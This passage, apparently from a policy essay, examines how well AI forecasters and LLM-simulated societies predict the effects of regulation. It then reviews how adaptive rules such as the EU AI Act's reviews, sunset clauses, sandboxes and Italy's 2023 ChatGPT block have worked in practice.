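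For a regulator, this is the most serious weakness in the results. Thousands of people bet on elections and interest rates, so an AI forecaster can start from a good market price and adjust it, but there is no busy market on whether a reporting rule will push small developers out of a country. The forecaster would have to answer that question without a price, and its score on questions that had one is weak evidence of how well it would do.

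### Simulated societies

Simulation might help where no market exists. A researcher gives a language model a description of a person, asks how that person would respond to something, and repeats this for thousands of people. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this method on 70 American survey experiments, in which researchers had shown people different texts and measured how their answers changed. GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results the model could not have read. The model tended to overestimate the size of the effects, so it was better at ranking the texts than at predicting how much each would change opinion.

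In the same year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. Language-model agents built from the interviews matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies on a national panel and on "digital twins", simulated versions of the same people. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their twin was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, so simulations could miss cascading effects, which often start with unusual people, such as the first trader to smuggle a chip or the first engineer to redesign one. The twins were more accurate for educated, well-off and politically moderate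 people, so a government that relied on them would understand those citizens much better than others.

All these studies measure how a person reacts to a question, which is at most the first step in a cascade. Simulating later steps requires agents that react to one another. AgentSociety, a simulator that Chinese researchers described in 2025, contains more than 10,000 agents that work, shop and talk to each other. Its developers simulated a universal basic income and reported that the results agreed with real experiments. But the agents' language model may have learned about those experiments in training, in which case the agreement reflects recall more than prediction. A better test would be to simulate a policy whose results nobody knows yet.

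*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, a 2025 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, found that many researchers judged their simulations by whether the behaviour looked believable. A model trained on human writing can easily produce a believable society that still responds to a new tax in the wrong direction. Lucas's objection to economic forecasts also applies, because the models learned from people living under the old rules.

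Simulated governments are even harder to check. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, Anthony Corso and colleagues had national security experts and language models play out the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its actions. A simulator that responds so little to who is in charge would probably also have missed the two most badly missed effects of the chip controls, which were Trump's decision to loosen them and Beijing's decision to limit purchases.

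### The path not taken

Even an excellent forecaster would find the effects of policy harder to predict than elections, because a policy forecast is conditional. It states what will happen if a government adopts a rule and what will happen if it doesn't. Once the government decides, nobody can observe the outcome of the other choice, so at most half of the forecast can be scored.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think the AIs have improved since, but would not guess by how much. A new benchmark should give a better answer in a few months.

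There is also a trap in the question itself. "If the government adopts this rule, how likely is a serious incident?" is different from "How much would this rule change the chance of a serious incident?" Governments tend to adopt strict rules when they already see trouble coming. Suppose that there is an even chance of warning signs next year, and that the figures are as follows:

| Situation | Chance of adopting the rule | Incident with the rule | Incident without it |
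|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| No warning signs | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The rule reduces the danger in both situations. The chance of an incident would be 17.5% if the government adopted the rule regardless of the signs, and 25% if it never adopted it. But a forecaster who answers the conditional question correctly will say 25% with the rule and 16% without it, because most governments that adopt the rule are already in trouble. An official who took the difference between those forecasts as the rule's effect would wrongly conclude that it causes incidents.

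Conditional markets have this flaw built in. In a conditional market, people bet on what will happen if a certain decision is made, and get their money back if it isn't. Even when the market works well, the prices settle at 25% and 16%, and anyone who bet on the true effect of the rule would lose money.

One fix is to forecast each situation separately and then combine the forecasts, which gives the right answer here. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to forecast but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the forecaster includes the right factors, and robust decision making has the same limitation.

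The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test how well AIs handle the difference. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe what happens with and without the change. This should show whether a forecaster confuses the two questions, but not whether it understands real governments, which are less predictable than the players of a game with fixed rules.

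### Keeping score on policy forecasts

Governments can apply a rule to some companies before others, choosing the order by lottery. The companies that have to wait show roughly what would have happened without the rule. A forecaster can then predict the difference between the groups and be scored against the actual difference.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission did nearly this in 2005 to help decide whether to keep certain limits on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). It ranked the stocks in a broad market index by trading volume and lifted the limits on every third one, about a thousand in all. In 2007 it lifted them for the rest.

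The experiment also shows how hard it is to find cascading effects afterwards. Dozens of academics later used it to look for effects on other things, such as how companies invested or kept their accounts. Davidson Heath, Matthew Ringgenberg and colleagues concluded in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023) that many of the effects reported in these studies may be false. The usual statistical test will wrongly show a change in about five of every hundred outcomes that the rule didn't affect. So researchers should say which side effects they expect before they look for them.

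The European Commission could have staggered its high-risk duties in this way, since thousands of companies sell or use software for hiring and lending. Staggering would work less well for rules on the leading labs. If a regulator chose two of five labs by lottery, there would be only ten possible pairs, so the chosen two would turn out to be the safest one time in ten even if the rule had no effect. The labs also compete, so customers who left a regulated lab for an unregulated one would make the rule look more harmful than it would be if it covered all five.

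A lottery can also fix conditional markets. A government could announce that it will decide one in every 20 suitable questions at random, and that bets count only in those cases. Prices would then reflect the rule's effect, because the warning signs could no longer influence the choice. Ministers might agree to this for the wording of a reporting form, but few would for a rule about catastrophic risk.

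The design that takes the fewest resources is pre-registration, in which forecasters commit to a prediction before the outcome is known. Each prediction needs a condition, a measurable outcome, a date, a probability and someone to judge whether it came true. A prediction about a limit on perplexity might read: "If the leading labs adopt the limit in 2027, they will spend at least twice as large a share of their training computation on reinforcement learning within a year of adopting it (70%)." Its Brier score would be 0.09 if it came true and 0.49 if it failed. If the labs never adopted the limit, the prediction would not be scored.

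Judging forecasters requires knowing the probabilities they gave. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes predictions and grades them itself a year later. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That 48% hit rate would be superb if the predictions were long shots and poor if they were near-certainties, but the count alone does not show which they were. Telling skill from luck also takes many forecasts. The White House managed to collect 47 American rules with both a forecast and a later study. A record of that length would usually be enough to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who tosses a coin, but not to distinguish one who is right 55% of the time from the coin-tosser.

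Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose that the more confidently forecasters predict a move into reinforcement learning, the more likely the authors of the limit are to close that loophole, so that the true chance of the move is

$$r(p) = 0.9 - 0.6\,p$$

where $p$ is the published forecast. Forecasters who published 90% would cause the chance to fall to 36%. Only a forecast of about 56% would come true as often as it said, because $r(0.5625) = 0.5625$. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast like this exists whenever people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Finding it requires knowing the reaction, though, which is itself a prediction about adaptive actors.

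The 90% forecast would score badly in this example, yet it did the most good because it led the drafters to fix the rule. An agency that judged its forecasters only by their scores would penalize them for useful forecasts. It could instead pick a few minor rules at random, keep the forecasts for those rules sealed until the results were in, and publish all the other forecasts. The sealed forecasts would show how accurate the forecasters were, but the agency would have to write those few rules without their advice.

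## Do adaptive rules adapt, and are reversible ones reversed?

If forecasting isn't enough, governments can write rules that they expect to correct later. But this also relies on a forecast that officials will notice when a rule is failing and change it for that reason. The record of reviews, expiry dates and repeals shows how often they do. A fair test has to count both bad rules that were kept and good rules that were dropped.

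### Eight EU laws and fourteen criteria

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) assessed eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria. The criteria covered what regulators monitor, what prompts a review, which parts of a law can change, and who is responsible for learning from experience.

| Feature | Laws out of eight |
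|---|---|
| Requires data on the law's effects | About six |
| Requires reports that computers can process | Two |
| Gives regulators real-time data | One, for the largest online platforms |
| Sets concrete indicators of performance | Two |
| Leaves reviews optional, with phrases such as "where appropriate" | Six |
| Lets anyone but the Commission start a revision | None |

Schrepel, who teaches law in Amsterdam, concludes that the EU built "sensors without reflexes". But he scored the texts of the laws, not what officials did with them. Nearly any EU law, digital or not, would also fail the criterion in the last row, because the EU's treaties give the Commission an almost exclusive right to propose legislation. A law could still oblige the Commission to start a review when national authorities report enough problems, which is roughly what Schrepel wants.

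Two of Schrepel's claims about the AI Act don't match its text. He writes that the Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list but cannot remove them. Paragraph 3 of *Article 7* lets the Commission remove a use if it no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. He also writes that the Commission "may" propose amendments when technology changes, but the official wording of *Article 112* is "shall, if necessary". The Commission still decides what is necessary, so this correction doesn't undermine his complaint about discretion.

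In practice he may be nearly right about removals. The Commission can add a use to the list by showing that it is at least as risky as those already there, but to remove one it must show, among other things, that people would be no less protected. The high-risk duties often provide that protection, so this condition will be difficult to meet unless another law covers the same ground. It is not yet clear how the Commission will interpret the condition, because lawmakers postponed the part of the Act containing Article 7 to December 2027. The Commission's first five-year mandate to change the list began in August 2024, so two-thirds of it will have passed by then, though the mandate renews itself unless Parliament or the member states object.

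### The AI Act's first review

Article 112 requires the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, report on the Act's supervision by August 2028, and evaluate the whole Act by August 2029. The first yearly check was due in August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026), and delivered the check on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

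The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on a consultation of the member states, 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and a review of 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved a closer look. The Commission found one likely gap, concerning AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. It left the high-risk list unchanged and chose to monitor other concerns, such as AI companions and therapy chatbots. Most of the member states that took part thought it was too early to change anything, since the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

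The database draws mostly on news reports, so it is more likely to include a scandal than a lending program that wrongly rejects applicants without drawing attention. It also has no incidents after May 2025, a year before the Commission published its findings.

Lawmakers did close the gap in July by adopting the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans such systems from 2 December 2026 and cites the review clause. But the review probably did not cause the ban. Around the turn of the year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had made large numbers of sexualised images of real people, causing an outcry across Europe. By March, before the review was finished, lawmakers and governments were already pushing for a ban.

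The July law also loosened some rules. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Companies complained about the burden, especially on smaller firms, and lawmakers changed the rule to require only that they support staff in learning about AI. The same law postponed the high-risk duties, after delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden of complying "heavier than expected". So the EU had learned mostly about how hard the Act was to comply with. It could not have learned whether the high-risk duties protect anyone, because they had never applied. According to The Regulatory Review, commentators also saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed the EU to go easier on large American AI companies.

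The AI Act therefore adapted in both directions within two years of entering into force, faster than one would expect from Schrepel's scores. But the changes came through ordinary legislation, under pressure from a scandal and from companies, while the mechanism designed for adapting the Act ran late.

### California's yearly check

California's SB 53, which has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026, has a narrower review clause. Every year the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology, and recommend changes. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training a model if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that.

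The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the clause has no track record yet. The definition of a frontier model is an obvious place for the department to begin, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less training computation than it requires. Unless the definition changes, developers may not have to publish the safety information the law requires for new frontier models, even when a model is among the best in the world.

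The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to enact them. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so even a quick amendment in 2027 would not apply until 2028. At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold in the meantime.

### What 32 American programmes did

American agencies began promising to review their rules much earlier. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, collected 32 reported federal initiatives for revising rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. To count as planned adaptation, a programme had to commit in advance to reconsidering a policy from scratch, and it had to gather new evidence for that purpose.

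Five of the 32 programmes qualified. More than half dropped out at the first step, because McCray and his colleagues could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they did not involve substantive changes. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and there was no sign that any agency had kept them. A few other programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence, and some gathered evidence without using it to change rules. One road safety agency published a series of studies on how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

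The survey was informal and relied on the memories of lawyers and officials, so it may have missed some successes. It also defined success strictly. But it looked for successes where they seemed most likely, among agencies that presidents had ordered to review their rules. Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton all issued such orders, but only Bush's left a public account of what agencies did in response.

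The best of the five is the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for air pollution. In 1977 Congress required the agency to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. The agency kept missing the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Still, it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The first standard for particles covered all sizes, but research showed that the small ones did most of the harm, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had funded ten years of research for the coming reviews. Officials and scientists had a reason to find out more because they knew the standards would be reviewed again.

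Air safety has no fixed schedule for reviewing its rules. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident and recommends changes, but other agencies decide whether to make them. By 2010 it had issued over 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the responsible authorities had adopted more than 80%. This system looks like the most successful example, but plane crashes are hard to hide and investigators can usually establish their cause, an advantage that an AI regulator may lack.

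Outsiders imposed all of the most prominent review programmes on agencies, which had reasons to resist them. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, officials dislike looking indecisive, and reopening old rules takes money from new ones. McCray and his colleagues were more surprised that companies and campaigners didn't ask for reviews either. They guess that companies prefer a bad rule to one that keeps changing, and that campaigners fear losing if they have to argue for the same rule repeatedly.

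### Conditional approval for drugs

Later work extended the idea to other fields. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) summarises a 2016 conference that covered natural hazards, self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, described adaptive licensing for medicines, in which a regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, on conditions and for a limited group of patients, then observes how they do and adjusts the licence.

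The United States has used a similar method for decades. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug on preliminary evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the company then runs a trial to test whether patients benefit. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed the 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2013 and 2017.

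More than five years later, 20 of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, at least nine of them without proof of benefit. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided.

The ten withdrawals show that a provisional decision can be reversed even when a company is earning money from it. But this was close to a best case, with one regulator, a clear question and a trial that the company had agreed to run. Even so, one decision in seven was still open after a median of more than six years. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the follow-up trial be under way before approval, and made it easier to withdraw a drug.

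### Expiry dates and sandboxes

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This reverses the usual advantage of the status quo, because supporters of the law have to win a vote to keep it.

Temporary measures often become permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, put an expiry date on 16 of its surveillance powers. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because it could not agree on new terms. In the invented licence example, a temporary licence was better than a year's wait only if repeal failed less than about 7% of the time, and 14 in 16 is far above that. The comparison isn't quite fair, since some of those powers may have deserved to stay.

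A rule can also expire before there is enough evidence to judge it. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in September 2004. That year, Christopher Koper and colleagues assessed the ban for the Justice Department and judged that it was still too early for a firm verdict on its effect on gun crime, partly because the law had let people keep the large magazines they already owned.

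Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed general sunset laws that put agencies up for regular review. Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Legislators had found the reviews slow and expensive. Texas kept its system and, by its own count, has abolished about 40 agencies. It has a permanent review staff, which most states never paid for.

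A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies try a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016, for financial technology. It received 146 applications for its first two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to testing. About 90% of the companies that completed testing in the first round moved towards a wider launch.

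In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements measured how entering the sandbox affected companies' funding. Companies that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than companies that had not, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The regulator picked the entrants, so some of this difference may come from its choosing promising companies. The study also did not examine whether the sandbox improved the rules. An adaptive regulator would need to know what it had learned from the tests and what it changed as a result, which funding figures don't show.

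The EU is expanding its AI sandboxes. The July 2026 law lets the Commission's AI Office run one for the whole Union, with priority for smaller companies, and allows more testing in real conditions outside sandboxes. These changes could help small firms comply, but they will produce less evidence about cascading effects, because a company that knows a regulator is watching is unlikely to try its best way around a rule.

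### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, did not check users' ages, and had recently exposed some users' details in a leak. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Two weeks later the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, gave Europeans a form for objecting to it, and asked new Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

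David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block's effects in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose, as did searches for tools that bypass blocks. These results suggest that many people soon regained access to ChatGPT or found something similar.

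In their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. They found that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The halving in the first study is therefore a poor guide to how much the ban harmed Italy. Even with a clear starting date and plenty of data, the same researchers got different answers about the direction of the effect.

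The rise in circumvention was easier to foresee, since people nearly always try to get around a block on something they use every day. Circumvention also limited what the authority could achieve by force, but the authority still got OpenAI to change its practices, which was the purpose of the order. It lifted the block because OpenAI had met its conditions, not because anyone had shown that the original worries were wrong, and it left the question of the training data for later.

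### Two American reversals

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, told federal agencies to carry out more than a hundred tasks and required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it the previous July, so the decision did not depend on how the order had worked. After revoking the order, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under it.

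The reversal was quick but incomplete. Agencies had already finished most of their tasks, and some of the guidance they had written stayed in use. The federal order's reporting threshold also survived, because California and New York later put the same figure into their own laws.

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It required companies to take care that software used for decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies lobbied against it, and in August 2025, after failing to agree on a new version, legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that criticised the Colorado law by name and set up a task force to sue states over their AI rules. In 2026 legislators replaced the law with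 a narrower one before companies had to comply with the original.

Nobody could have had evidence of how the Colorado law worked, because it had not been tried. Legislators had forecasts of its costs, mostly from companies that would have to pay them, and they faced a threat from Washington. The forecasts may have been right, but the state gave up its chance to find out. The Trump administration also withdrew the diffusion rule for chips before it had been tried.

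Of these reversals, only Italy's followed something that happened under the rule. The others followed elections, lobbying or pressure from another government. Officials who promise a temporary rule can't ensure that it will be withdrawn only if it is wrong, because a rule that is easy to withdraw is easy to drop even when it is right. That isn't a good reason to wait, though, because a government that drops a useful rule for political reasons probably wouldn't have adopted one after a year of study either.

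### Uncertainty, capture and delay

Companies complain that it is hard to plan for rules that may change. In ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market*, industry figures welcomed the AI Act's new dates because doubt about the old ones had caused friction. But the change left companies that had prepared early for August 2026 worse off than those that had done nothing, because they had spent money sooner than they needed to.

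Suppose that preparing on time costs a company 10, while ignoring the deadline costs 25 in fines and rushed work if the deadline holds, and nothing for now if it moves. If $p$ is the chance of a postponement, the company prepares only when

$$25\,(1-p) > 10$$

or when $p$ is below 60%. Each postponement gives companies a reason to raise their estimate of $p$, so a government that adapts its deadlines too readily will eventually find that nobody is ready for them. Schrepel's answer is to keep the basic duties stable and let only technical details change quickly, such as thresholds and lists. It would also help to do as the Italian authority did and publish what will end or change a rule, so that companies can predict the process even if they can't predict the result.

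Capture is the risk that a regulated industry or its political allies will come to control the review. McCray and his colleagues found that all five successful programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. This helps, but politicians can undo it. In 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency's leaders disbanded the expert panel reviewing the soot standard, and in 2020 the agency kept the yearly limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Under a new president, it cut the limit to 9 in 2024. In November 2025, under Trump again, it asked a court to strike down the lower limit. The science changed much less than the policy over this period. The transport safety board has been better protected since 1975, when Congress made it fully independent after a dispute over whether the government had resisted its advice about faulty cargo doors.

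Reviewers also need secure funding. The committee that updates American nutrition standards reviewed them about every five years until it lost its core funding in 1995. Since then it has had to find sponsors for each review.

Some changes outlast the rule that caused them. Chinese chip buyers, for example, stayed wary after Washington relaxed its export controls. No review procedure can undo such changes, but officials can choose measures with fewer lasting effects. A reporting duty is safer than a block in this respect, because people don't learn to evade a duty that falls on someone else.

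The hardest objection to answer about adaptive AI rules is that they change too slowly. Even the EU's fast route, in which the Commission changes a list or threshold on its own, normally gives Parliament and the member states three months to object, and either can extend this to six. On METR's trend, time horizons would roughly triple in six months. Emergency powers are quicker, and the Italian authority needed no new law to act. It then settled its conditions and lifted the order in less than a month, partly because OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market. A developer of open-weight models would have had less reason to cooperate, and the authority could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded.

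Deadlines work better when someone outside the agency can enforce them. Lawsuits forced the Environmental Protection Agency to begin reviews it had put off, whereas McCray and his colleagues could not confirm that any of the six agencies with unenforced review cycles had kept to them. The Commission was nine months late with its first AI Act review and faced no penalty. Legislators could also decide beforehand what happens if nobody acts. If California's department recommended a new definition of a frontier model, for instance, the law could adopt it automatically after 90 days unless the legislature voted it down. Those who wanted to keep an outdated threshold would then have to win a vote, though the change would give a small state department much more power and companies a much stronger reason to lobby it.
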